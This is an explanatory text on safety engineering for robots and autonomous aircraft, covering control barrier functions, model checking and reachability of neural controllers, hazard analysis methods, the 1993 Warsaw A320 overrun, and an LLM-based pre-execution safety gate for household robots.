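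Experts had used earlier flights to define a cautious safe zone. Lal and colleagues enlarged it by running the backup's equations backwards from the zone to find states from which the backup could return the aircraft to it within a fixed time. For example, if the backup makes a deviation x shrink according to x′ = −2x, and the safe zone runs from −1 to 1, then running the equation backwards for 0.35 seconds extends the zone to about ±2. In simulations on the aircraft's own computers, a larger zone let the network fly more of the time. The aircraft might stall in the added part of the zone, but the backup would recover it within the fixed time, provided the equations describe the aircraft accurately.

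### A simulated Cessna

Harper and Winfield tested their method on a simulated aircraft with the characteristics of a Cessna 182. The goal was straight and level flight at 67 metres per second, with no sideslip or vertical speed. The lower layer controlled velocity. Its modules always produced a command, so they had to be at the bottom. The upper layer controlled the direction the aircraft pointed, and its main module, Level Out, acted only when necessary. Protection modules kept the aircraft within the limits that the other modules required.

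Harper and Winfield started the simulation from various conditions, and every path they plotted converged on a small region around the goal. Some paths turned away from level flight at first and then came back, as the second-order theorem allows. The velocities became noisy near the goal. Harper and Winfield suggest this happened because the velocity modules were always active and responded to every disturbance from the layer above.

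The aircraft did not settle at exactly level flight, which they attribute to interference between the modules. They had defined liveness as asymptotic stability, which means convergence to the goal itself, but the experiment shows only the weaker property of convergence to a region. This may be adequate for an aircraft that stays within a degree of level, but they call the region small without giving its size.

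The simulation also left out actuator delays. If its brakes took 0.2 seconds to act, the docking robot would roll out to 1.2 metres before it began to slow and turn back at 1.37 metres, well beyond the 1.22 metres the theorem allowed. Harper and Winfield hoped a third-order theorem would deal with such delays.

### Why instability does not guarantee safety

None of the six steps prevents a module from entering a hazardous state. Harper and Winfield proposed to add this safeguard by treating safety as instability. They reasoned that if the machine is unstable at a hazardous state, its path will always lead away from it. The abstract of Harper and Winfield (2006), in *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, describes the method as a way to prove safety properties. But the longer paper says that proving safety would require a second-order theorem about instability,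 which was still in progress, and that the aircraft experiment concerned only liveness.

A pendulum shows why such a theorem would not be enough. Take a weight on a rigid rod that swings without friction. The upright position is unstable, since the slightest push makes the weight fall. If θ is the angle from upright, g is gravity and L is the length of the rod, the motion obeys

θ″ = (g/L) sin θ

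and the quantity ½θ′² + (g/L) cos θ, a measure of energy, stays constant. Suppose the pendulum passes through the bottom at a speed of

2√(g/L) cos(ε/2)

The pendulum then climbs until it is ε from upright, stops and falls back. For an ε of 1 degree, the required speed is 99.996 per cent of the speed that would take it to the top. A slightly higher speed would bring it closer to upright, and it would come equally close on both sides on every swing. If the hazard is being within 2 degrees of upright, this pendulum keeps entering it, even though the upright position is unstable.

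Instability means only that some paths that start very near a state move away from it. Those paths may return later, and paths from elsewhere may come arbitrarily close to the state. Many hazards, such as hitting a wall at speed, aren't resting states. Harper and Winfield correctly described what they needed to prove, which is that the machine never comes closer to the hazard than some known distance, but instability doesn't guarantee this.

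### Staying inside a safe set

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, also treat asymptotic stability as a form of liveness, but they match safety with invariance. A set of states is invariant if every path that starts in the set stays in it. If the set contains no hazards, no path that starts in it can reach one.

In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the basic test for invariance in a paper written in German. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version. The test uses a smooth function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If h has a non-zero slope everywhere on the edge, the set is invariant exactly when the system's motion does not decrease h at any point on the edge.

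For the pendulum, the safe set can be all states with no more energy than the pendulum would have at rest 10 degrees from upright. Energy never increases, so a pendulum that starts in the set stays there, and it can't get within 10 degrees of upright because it lacks the energy to climb that high.

A robot's controller can choose between motor commands, so an engineer also has to work out which states leave at least one safe choice. Viability theory studies this problem. Suppose a robot is 0.3 metres from a wall, approaching at 1 m/s, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². It hasn't hit the wall yet, but it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so no command can prevent a collision. The set of safe states therefore has to exclude this state as well as the collision itself.

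A control barrier function is an h for which the controller always has a command that keeps the machine in the safe set. For the robot and the wall, a suitable h is the gap minus the braking distance:

h = x − v²/2b

where x is the gap, v the speed towards the wall and b the maximum braking. Ames and colleagues give a general recipe that leads to the same function. Choose an emergency manoeuvre, here full braking, and let h be the smallest gap that would occur if the robot started the manoeuvre now.

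Nagumo's test applies only at the edge, and waiting until then would mean a sudden emergency stop. A control barrier function allows h to fall inside the set but limits how fast. One simple limit is h′ ≥ −h, so that h falls more slowly as it approaches zero. With b = 1 and an acceleration of a, the calculation is:

1. The gap changes at the rate x′ = −v, and the speed at the rate v′ = a.
2. Therefore h′ = −v − va = −v(1 + a).
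3. The condition h′ ≥ −h becomes a ≤ h/v − 1.

At 1 metre per second, this gives the following limits:

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | 1.0 m/s² | Speed up |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0 | Keep its speed, but not increase it |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | −0.7 m/s² | Brake fairly hard |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² | Brake fully |

A filter between the behaviour modules and the motor can enforce this. It passes on commands below the limit and replaces higher ones with the limit. The modules can then be as complicated as the designer likes, because the proof depends only on the filter. Ames and colleagues describe small wheeled robots that used barriers to stay in lane and keep their distance from a robot ahead.

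The plain gap, h = x, does not work as a barrier because its rate of change is −v, which the robot can't alter instantly. The same problem with momentum led to the second-order theorem. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) deals with it by extending the barrier with a second function based on h and its rate of change. For the wall, a simple version is x − v, which requires the speed in metres per second never to exceed the gap in metres. But at 3 m/s and 3 metres from the wall, the robot would have to brake at 3 m/s² to obey this rule, and it can manage only 1 m/s². The barrier based on braking distance avoids this problem because it accounts for the brakes' limit.

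A barrier guarantees safety but not liveness (that the robot eventually reaches its goal). Ames and colleagues can add a Lyapunov function to require progress toward the goal, but their controller relaxes this requirement when it conflicts with the barrier. The safety proof also holds only if the braking deceleration b is no greater than the floor allows.

### Checking every state of a behaviour tree

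Robots also switch between behaviours, and engineers can check this switching with model checking, in which a program examines every state that a finite model can reach. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to behaviour trees. In one example, a drone on a grid chooses its direction arbitrarily. Model checking shows that the drone can always still reach its goal, but that it may never get there, because it could fly north and south forever.

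Their tool treats each pass through the tree as a single step, instead of taking a separate step for each node. On a tree of 2,055 nodes, it checked one kind of property in 2.2 seconds and another in 154 seconds. When it took a separate step for each node, it could not check either kind within five minutes on trees of 519 nodes or more.

However, the number of nodes doesn't reliably predict how hard a model is to check. The model with 2,055 nodes had only about 8,200 possible states. A drone controller with a little over 30 nodes had more than 7 million reachable states, and checking that it stayed within its height limits took 87 seconds. After Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree to store less information about unfinished actions, it had fewer than 100,000 reachable states and the check took half a second.

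They also found a fault in the original drone controller, which came from another group's paper. If the battery became low and then critical, the response to the first event could block the response to the second, and the drone would then fail to land. The other group's checks had not covered the battery. Faster checking lets engineers test more properties, but they still have to identify which properties to test.

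Another experiment replaced the drone's route-finding program with a neural network. The drone flew on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles, so the tool could run the network on all 10,000 combinations of position and goal. It stored the results as a table, much as Harper and Winfield had done for their modules. The tool checked two networks, one with perfect accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95 per cent. The drone never hit an obstacle with either network, but it always reached its goal only with the perfect one. With the other, it sometimes stopped on the way and stayed there. The second network is another case of safety without liveness, and a test of its average accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem.

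The tool checks a simplified model, in which the surroundings change only between passes through the tree and the drone moves in whole squares. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) notes that the number of states in a tree is hard to predict, and that models running in parallel tend to multiply the total. Two parts with 10,000 states each could have 100 million combinations. For a model too large to check in advance, the paper suggests simplifying it or monitoring the robot while it runs.

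### Neural controllers in continuous motion

A table of grid squares won't do for an aircraft, whose position and speed vary continuously. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states at once:

1. Start with a region that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Compute a region that contains every command the neural network could give for those states.
3. Compute a region that contains every state the machine could reach before the next command.
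4. Repeat until the end of the chosen period.

If none of these regions touches a hazard, no path from the starting region can reach one in that time. But each region usually includes some states that the machine can't reach, and these errors build up. So if a region touches a hazard, the result is inconclusive unless a simulation finds a path to the hazard. Dividing the starting region into smaller pieces reduces the errors but takes longer.

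*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. The table shows some of their results alongside those for behaviour trees.

| System | Size | Time to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree, model checking | 2,055 nodes, about 8,200 states | 2.2 or 154 seconds, depending on the property | Completed |
| Drone with neural network, model checking | 1,000 neurons, 10,000 possible inputs | About 1 second for obstacles, 9 to 33 for reaching the goal | Both networks safe, one always reached its goal |
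| Cruise control, reachability | 5 layers of 20 neurons, 5 seconds of driving | 0.1 to 3.2 seconds | All four tools proved it safe |
| Quadrotor, reachability | 12 state variables, 3 layers of 64 neurons, 5 seconds of flight | 33 seconds to 58 minutes | Two tools proved that it reached and held its height, a third could not |
| Spacecraft docking, reachability | 4 state variables, 2 layers of 256 neurons, 40 seconds | 7 to 95 seconds | Unsolved |

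The same 12 problems appeared in the previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of solved cases hardly changed in 2026, though one tool cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Training made a bigger difference. In a navigation problem, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network, but just over 2 seconds for one that its developers had trained to tolerate small changes in its inputs.

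Timing can also change whether a controller meets its specification. Three tools proved that the network for a single pendulum met its specification when it issued a new command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth treated the network as responding continuously and found a violation. Both results can be right because they describe systems with different timing.

None of the networks in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability among the current challenges in verifying neural networks, and the models that now control household and warehouse robots have billions of parameters. The proofs also cover only seconds of operation, although an engineer can extend one indefinitely if all the final states lie within the starting region and the conditions stay the same. For a large model, it is more practical to leave the network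 unverified and put a small, verified filter between it and the motors. The filter still needs the distance to the nearest person, which many robots estimate from camera images using another neural network.

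## Hazards that arise without any failure

Before engineers can prove that a robot avoids hazards, they need a list of those hazards. They usually make this list by asking what would happen if each part of the machine failed. This works well for a lift or a chemical plant, but less well for a robot like Herbert, which could have closed its hand on a visitor's finger while every part was working correctly.

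### Looking for failures

Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, review the standard methods, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

Functional hazard assessment comes from the aircraft industry. The analyst goes through everything the system is meant to do and imagines three kinds of failure: the system doesn't act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, or acts wrongly. The analyst then works out the consequences for each phase of flight, because brake failure is more dangerous during landing than at 30,000 feet.

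HAZOP (short for "hazard and operability") comes from the chemical industry and starts at the boundary of the system. The analyst takes each flow across the boundary, such as a liquid, a force or a signal, and applies guide-words like "more", "less" and "reverse" to imagine how it could deviate. The University of York developed a version for software, SHARD, with six guide-words. Suppose a robot waiter's hand should grip a plastic cup with a force of 5 newtons:

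| Guide-word | Possible failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The hand doesn't close | The robot leaves without the drink |
| Commission | The hand closes when it should stay open | It traps someone's fingers |
| Early | It closes before it reaches the cup | It knocks the cup over |
| Late | It closes after the arm has started to lift | The cup tips |
| Coarse | The force is set to 500 newtons, which is outside the permitted range | It crushes the cup |
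| Subtle | The force is set to 3 newtons, which is permitted but too weak | The cup slips out halfway across the room |

Once engineers have a detailed design, they can use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each component can fail, such as a short circuit in a sensor, and trace the effects on the whole machine. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

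Suppose a robot hits a customer if its brakes fail, or if its camera and laser scanner both miss the person. The brakes fail once in 100,000 stops, and each sensor fails once in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, both fail once in a million stops, so the fault tree gives about 1.1 collisions per 100,000 stops. But if steam from the coffee machine blinds both sensors once in 10,000 stops, the total rises to about 11. Engineers can add the steam to the tree if they think of it.

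Dogramadzi and colleagues point out that a fault inside a system can affect safety only if it changes how the system interacts with the outside world. But harmful interactions can also occur without a fault. The guide-words help an analyst compare what a machine might do with what its designers intended, so they are of little use when the intended behaviour is itself dangerous in some situations. The corridor robot that got stuck between two boards, for instance, was turning away from the nearer obstacle as intended.

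### One failure in a billion hours

The same focus on failures lies behind the aviation target of one in a billion per flying hour. Harper reconstructs the argument from guidance that Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities published for large aircraft:

1. Large aircraft have about one fatal accident per million flying hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems cause about 10 per cent of these accidents, or one per ten million hours.
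3. A new type of aircraft has perhaps 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident.
4. If each has a probability of at most (10⁻⁶ × 0.1)/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the new type should be no more dangerous in this respect than existing ones.

Harper's objection concerns the other 90 per cent, which the argument attributes to human error, bad weather and similar causes. The argument assumes that a pilot handles every interaction between the aircraft and its surroundings, and that the systems only carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. This was reasonable when the controls were mostly cables and hydraulics, but an autonomous machine has to do the pilot's job as well.

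Suppose an autonomous aircraft dealt with weather and traffic exactly as well as human crews do. If all of the 90 per cent of accidents not caused by system failures carried over to it, it would have nine fatal accidents per ten million hours even if no part ever failed. That is nine times the allowance for system failures. The real figure would differ, since computers don't get tired but can have software bugs, and it can't be estimated from the target of one in a billion, which covers only system failures.

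Harper suspected that disturbances from the environment limit how safe such a machine can be. If so, it might not be worth reducing the risk from internal failures below about a tenth of the environmental risk. With the figures above, that would be 0.9 accidents per ten million hours, close to the existing allowance of one. But this reasoning depends on the environmental risk being fixed, and a better design might reduce it. Harper's main example was an accident in which Harper thought the machine had made the right decision.

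### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the 64 passengers and one of the six crew died. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online.

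A weather front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached, with heavy rain and sudden changes in the wind. An aircraft that had just landed reported wind shear, so the crew flew faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. At 50 feet they were nearly 30 knots above the recommended speed. The wind had also moved behind them, and the flight recorder showed a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, above the manual's limit of 10 knots.

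An A320 has three means of slowing down on the runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Each had its own condition for working:

- **Spoilers:** the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
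- **Thrust reversers:** the shock absorbers on both main gears are compressed.
- **Wheel brakes:** the wheels on both main gears are turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that a computer calculates.

A shock absorber compressed only under a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The pilot had banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds since first contact | Distance along the runway | Ground speed | Event |
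|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot selects full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left shock absorber compresses; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
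| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

The aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, before the spoilers and reversers unlocked. The wheel brakes took about four seconds longer. The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers. The embankment was 90 metres beyond the end of the runway.

### Was the braking logic right?

Harper argued that the system was right to wait, because braking with the weight unevenly distributed might have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. Harper thought the main cause was air traffic control giving the crew the wrong wind information, and that there was "no flaw in the system design". Harper was working partly from memory and invited corrections.

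The commission's findings support part of this. The aircraft was serviceable, the braking systems followed their specifications, and the tower's wind information was out of date. But the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew had heard the warnings and discussed the changing wind, and a cockpit display showed that the tailwind was over the limit. They could still have abandoned the landing. The commission added that design features limiting the use of the brakes had affected the crew's actions, as had gaps in the manual about how much runway a faster landing needs.

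Harper's explanation also doesn't quite fit the three devices. The wheel brakes could not engage until the wheels spun, however the weight was distributed, and a film of water probably kept the tyres from gripping. The spoilers needed weight on the wheels before they could deploy, although they are partly meant to put weight there. Some kind of lock was justified, because these devices can be deadly in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. But this lock also kept the spoilers down when the aircraft was already on the runway.

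Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated how strong this effect was. At 149 knots, when the nose wheels touched, the wings were still supporting 49.5 of the aircraft's almost 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6. Even with the wings level, the delay would have been about four seconds.

Leyman then varied the conditions one at a time. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, but his model matched the real landing closely. The runway was 2,830 metres long by his figures.

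| Change | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Spoilers and reversers unlock when one main gear and the nose gear touch | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning, so the wheels spin up and braking starts promptly | about 2,350 m |
| Speed and tailwind within the airline's limits, wings level | 2,225 m |

Any one of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, though the change in braking logic would have done so with only 85 metres to spare. (Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 metres for that change, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) Leyman concluded that there was little point in trying to isolate a single cause.

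Leyman also worked out that the logic would function at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add 20 knots when they expected wind shear, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather. Engineers could have found this by comparing the braking logic with the manual, so Warsaw is a poor example of a correct decision overwhelmed by the environment, even though no part failed. The designers had used the compression of two shock absorbers as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and in a fast, banked landing on a wet runway they compressed late. Leyman had heard that Airbus later changed the logic to remove some of the lift immediately on touchdown, which suggests that design changes could reduce this environmental risk.

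### A waiter's other encounters

Harper later worked with Dogramadzi and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory on a way to find such hazards earlier. In 2011 they were helping to write ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and at first wanted only to find more hazards for its list by analysing a robot that would serve drinks in a café.

The robot had been designed but not built. The analysts divided its work into tasks, such as taking an order and fetching the drink, and identified the internal processes each task would need. They applied SHARD's guide-words to the tasks in six sessions between April and June, but covered only part of the design because a full analysis would have taken too long.

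The results were useful but limited. The robot could drop a drink if its grip was too weak, so the team suggested a separate pressure sensor. Its arm might hit the bar, so it needed proximity sensors. But the team kept straying from the guide-words to discuss what the robot might encounter. If it crossed the room too fast, it might knock over a chair or hit a child, and no one could judge how serious the fault was without knowing which. The worksheet listed only the things the robot needed for its job.

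Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore distinguished mission interactions, which the task requires, from non-mission interactions, which are encounters with anything else. For the waiter, taking a cup from the bar is a mission interaction, and meeting a dog on the way is a non-mission one. They thought that handling non-mission interactions might be most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

A driverless train has far fewer non-mission interactions, because its designers fence off the track and someone supervises the line. Dogramadzi and colleagues call such a machine automatic, and reserve "autonomous" for one that must deal with non-mission interactions by itself. By that definition, a robot's autonomy depends partly on its surroundings, so a café robot becomes less autonomous if the owner bans dogs.

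Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in another team's analysis of a walking aid that could drive itself across a room to its user. They found that the published results included no hazards from anything unrelated to the aid's task, although the aid could easily meet a pet or a visitor on the way.

### Surveying the surroundings

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis starts from the place where the robot will work. Its guide-words help analysts list what is there:

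- **Environmental features:** types of area, floor surfaces, fixed features such as walls and doors, ambient conditions such as light and temperature, and anything else in the background.
- **Obstacles and simple objects:** things that look to the robot like a point, a line, a surface or a solid. Solids may be fixed, movable, or moving without a purpose, like a rolling ball.
- **Agents:** automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

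The categories describe shape and movement because a list of every kind of object would never end, whereas anything the robot can detect should fit one of a few shapes. For each item on their list, the analysts then work through these steps:

1. Describe what the robot should do when it meets the item.
2. Imagine how the encounter could go wrong. The robot might not respond at all, or it might do too little or too much.
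3. Work out who or what could come to harm.
4. Choose safety measures. Some are built in, such as soft materials or a weak motor. Others are active safeguards, such as an automatic stop. Where neither will do, the manufacturer has to rely on instructions to users.
5. Write at least one test for each hazard, to find out whether the measures work. Harper and Caleb-Solly describe this as a natural extension of the method.

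They mention a child, a guide dog and a hole in the floor as things a robot waiter might meet. The table covers these and adds a glass door and a spilled drink. Its measures and tests are illustrative.

| Item and category | Normal encounter | What could go wrong | Possible harm | Safety measures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child (person) | Robot keeps its distance | Child runs out from behind a table | Collision, scald from a hot drink | Lower speed near tables, lids on cups | Child-sized dummy crosses the robot's path from behind a table |
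| Guide dog (animal) | Robot goes round dog and owner | Robot detects two obstacles and drives between them | Harness catches, owner falls | Treat a person and a nearby dog as one obstacle | Actor walks past with a dummy dog on a harness |
| Hole in the floor (line, at its edge) | Robot stays clear | Forward-facing sensors detect nothing | Robot tips over onto someone | Downward-facing sensor that triggers a stop | Open hatch with a net beneath, in bright and dim light |
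| Glass door (fixed feature) | Robot waits until it opens | Laser beam passes through the glass | Broken glass, cuts | Sonar as well as laser, stickers on the glass | Clean, closed door with a dummy behind it |
| Spilled drink (surface) | Robot goes round it and alerts staff | Wheels slip when the robot brakes | Robot slides into a customer | Lower speed, wheel-slip sensor, prompt cleaning | Robot has to stop on a wet patch |

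None of these accidents requires a broken part. The engineers could calculate a safe speed for the child's row from the robot's stopping distance, but someone must first think to include the child. Safety measures can also create hazards. For example, a robot that always stops for a sleeping dog may block a fire exit.

Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest using the same list to choose training data. A vision system trained on images of thousands of dogs, but none in a harness, may not recognise that a guide dog and its owner are attached.

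### The Bristol trials

People outside the team first tried the survey in September 2011, at a workshop in Bristol. A group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They listed water and broken glass on the floor, where the robot could slip and fall, and a doorstep, where it could fall and hit someone. The first analysis had assumed a flat floor and prompt cleaning of any spills at the bar. For the doorstep, the new group similarly proposed an environment without small steps, along with a sensor pointing at the floor.

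They needed help from the method's inventors to finish, and ignored the column for details of how an encounter could fail because they found it hard to fill in.

Researchers at the same workshop also surveyed the hazards facing a robot for finding people in collapsed buildings. To deal with the edge of a vertical drop, they suggested sensors mounted high on the robot, hooks on its back and an explosive bolt to anchor it. No one involved knew enough about search and rescue to judge confidently whether the list of hazards was adequate.

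The longest trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot to guide elderly people around a care home. The student's list included guide dogs, children, full-height windows, the edges of holes and water on the floor. For a staircase alone, the worksheet listed 12 safety measures, from a baby gate to terrain scanners. One was a compass to detect that the robot was falling, which seems a poor choice because a compass measures heading. The student compiled the list by brainstorming, without inspecting a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge some entries.

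The trials make it plausible that the survey helps people find hazards they would miss with SHARD. They don't show how many more people find with the survey, because Dogramadzi and colleagues give no counts of hazards and no group completed both analyses of one design. All the trials were on designs, so none could show whether the measures would prevent accidents.

### How complete is the list?

Dogramadzi and colleagues admit that their categories are arbitrary, although they tried to define them so that everything would fit somewhere. Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that there is still no proof the guide-words are complete.

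Combinations make the problem much worse. A wet floor or a running child might be manageable alone, but a child running across a wet floor is not. If a café has 100 relevant features, they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At five minutes each, the pairs would take one analyst about ten working weeks and the groups of three more than six years. Dogramadzi and colleagues expected analysis by hand to become prohibitively expensive as robots took on more tasks in more places, and thought the robots would eventually have to identify new hazards for themselves.

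Harper and Caleb-Solly propose basing the guide-words on an ontology, a formal classification of the kinds of thing that exist and how they relate. They want categories that cover everything and never overlap, which would rule out many meaningless combinations. Its most abstract layer would cover objects, events and causes in general, the second would cover one field, such as roads, and the third would cover one type of machine. They compared several existing ontologies and chose the Unified Foundational Ontology, which they plan to modify.

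They expect the abstract layer to be complete but think the next layer will have gaps. An analyst can list all the parts of a road, such as bends and junctions, but not all the roads that could be built from them. They hope that analysts will at least know where the gaps are. This would help, but analysts can still miss hazards when their categories are complete. For example, the category "animal" includes guide dogs, but an analyst who has never seen one in a café may list only cats.

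A manufacturer may not need a complete list of hazards. British law requires it to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it may have a defence if it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. The survey should help the manufacturer show that it looked for hazards systematically. Harper and Caleb-Solly prefer this kind of argument to a calculated probability of failure, because leaving out a single hazard can make the calculation wrong. They accept that the remaining risk could still be too high, and leave lawmakers to decide whether it is.

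The manufacturer can also record its doubts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, in which engineers attach "defeaters" to their claims. A defeater may be a reason to think that a claim is false, or only a reason to doubt it. Suppose the claim is that the survey found every foreseeable hazard in the café. An unlisted trapdoor would show that the claim is false. If nobody on the team has watched the café at lunchtime, that is a reason for doubt, which the team can address by observing the café then.

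### Two other ways to look for the glass door

Dogramadzi and colleagues thought that STAMP, Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, might also help with non-mission interactions. The hazard analysis that goes with it is called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). It treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the harms to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In the café this would include the manager and the cleaner as well as the robot. The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe. For "drive forward", the possibilities include:

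- **Not giving it:** the robot stays parked in front of a fire exit.
- **Giving it:** the robot drives at a closed glass door.
- **Giving it at the wrong time:** the robot sets off while a customer is still taking a cup from its tray.
- **Continuing it for too long:** the robot is still moving when a child steps out.

These resemble SHARD's guide-words, but STPA analysts look for causes more widely. The Bristol team traced problems to faults in the robot's internal functions. An STPA analyst would also look for cases where a working controller has the wrong information. The robot may drive at the glass door because its laser gives the same reading as for an open doorway. It may brake too late on a wet floor because the cleaner had no way to tell it that the floor had been mopped. At Warsaw, the command to extend the spoilers came late because the controller's test for being on the ground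 was not yet satisfied.

Carmakers use ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because the design is inadequate for some situation, or because people misuse the car in foreseeable ways. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for a limitation in the design and a triggering condition that exposes it. They then try to reduce the number of known dangerous situations and to discover unknown ones.

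A café robot is not a car, but its engineers could borrow the approach. The four methods would deal with the glass door quite differently:

| Method | Starting point | Likely entry for the glass door |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD | The robot's functions | "Obstacle detection omitted", with a sensor fault as the cause |
| Environmental survey | What is in the café | "Glass door", with a collision as the consequence |
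| STPA | Commands and the information behind them | "Drive forward" while the laser reading suggests an open doorway |
| ISO 21448 | Limitations of the design | The laser cannot reliably detect glass, and a clean, closed door triggers the problem |

The survey is the most direct way to find the door, but the last two better explain why the robot would hit it. They can also lead an engineer to other cases with the same cause, such as a glass display cabinet. But each depends on someone who knows that lasers do not detect glass reliably.

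### Household robots

Homes are harder to survey than cafés because people keep rearranging them. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a household robot can cause harm even when each of its components does what its designers intended. In one of their examples, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot checks that its arm won't touch the pitcher, lifts the lamp and pulls the pitcher off the table. A survey that listed the lamp, the cord and the pitcher separately could miss this hazard, which comes from how they are connected.

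Other hazards depend on what the robot did earlier. If someone gives it a new task while it is carrying a hot drink, it has to put the drink down safely first. If someone interrupts it while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, it should not use that cloth on a pale chair, even if its records list the cloth as cleaned.

Tsai and colleagues propose testing robots with pairs of situations that differ in only one respect. For example, the lamp and pitcher would stand in the same places, and only the route of the cord would change. A robot that behaves identically in both cases has probably not taken the cord into account.

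Their household scenarios are hypothetical, but they also cite trials of CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images and keeps a robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, all the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that identifying a danger may be harder than avoiding it.

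Language models can now do some of the hazard analysis each time someone gives a robot a command. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SafeGate. Before the robot makes a plan, a language model checks the task, the surroundings and the user in turn for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. A hazard is consequential if the result of an action is dangerous even when the action is not, as when a robot leaves a box at the top of the stairs.

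One of their sample commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The model might report that the coffee could scald someone, that there is a toy on the route and that it doesn't know the daughter's age. Conventional software then matches each hazard to a library of templates that people have written, and applies fixed rules:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command. Throwing a knife at someone is an example.
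2. If a hazard matches no template, stop until someone adds one.
3. If critical information is missing, ask for it. Here the system would ask how old the daughter is.
4. Otherwise, allow the task under a "contract". This sets conditions that must hold throughout, such as keeping the cup upright, along with checks before particular actions and reasons to stop.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands, in 30 simulated household scenarios and on a physical robot. It accepted significantly fewer unsafe or defective commands than other systems did, and still accepted most of the harmless ones. Unlike the Bristol worksheets, SafeGate also accounts for the particular user and the current state of the room.

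However, the fixed rules apply only to hazards and unknowns in the language model's output. If the output includes a hazard that has no template, the system stops as a precaution. If it omits the glass door, the rules have nothing to match, and the system may allow the task. A survey of the home could reduce this risk by giving the model a list of features to consider.

When a template is missing, SafeGate prompts the user to create it. This lets the library grow to suit each household, but a parent who only wants coffee delivered may end up writing a safety rule for the robot.

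## Assuring a controller that changes after approval

A family that adds a safety template to SafeGate ends up with software SafeGate's developers never tested in that form. Adaptive control raises the same problem many times a second, so an hour after engineers approve an adaptive controller, it may respond differently than it did when they approved it.

### What the approval covers

A controller's command u depends on its current readings, s, and on its adjustable numbers, θ:

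u = c(s, θ)

Testers check the machine with particular values of θ. In a fixed controller those values stay the same, so the tests remain evidence about the machine in service. In an adaptive controller, θ depends on its starting values and all sensor input since then, so two robots that were identical when they left the factory may respond differently to the same person a month later.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, point out that airborne software has to behave in service as it did in testing. An adaptive program can meet this rule in a narrow sense, because it gives the same output given the same inputs and starting values. But no aircraft has the same history twice, so this repeatability is little help in predicting what the program will do.

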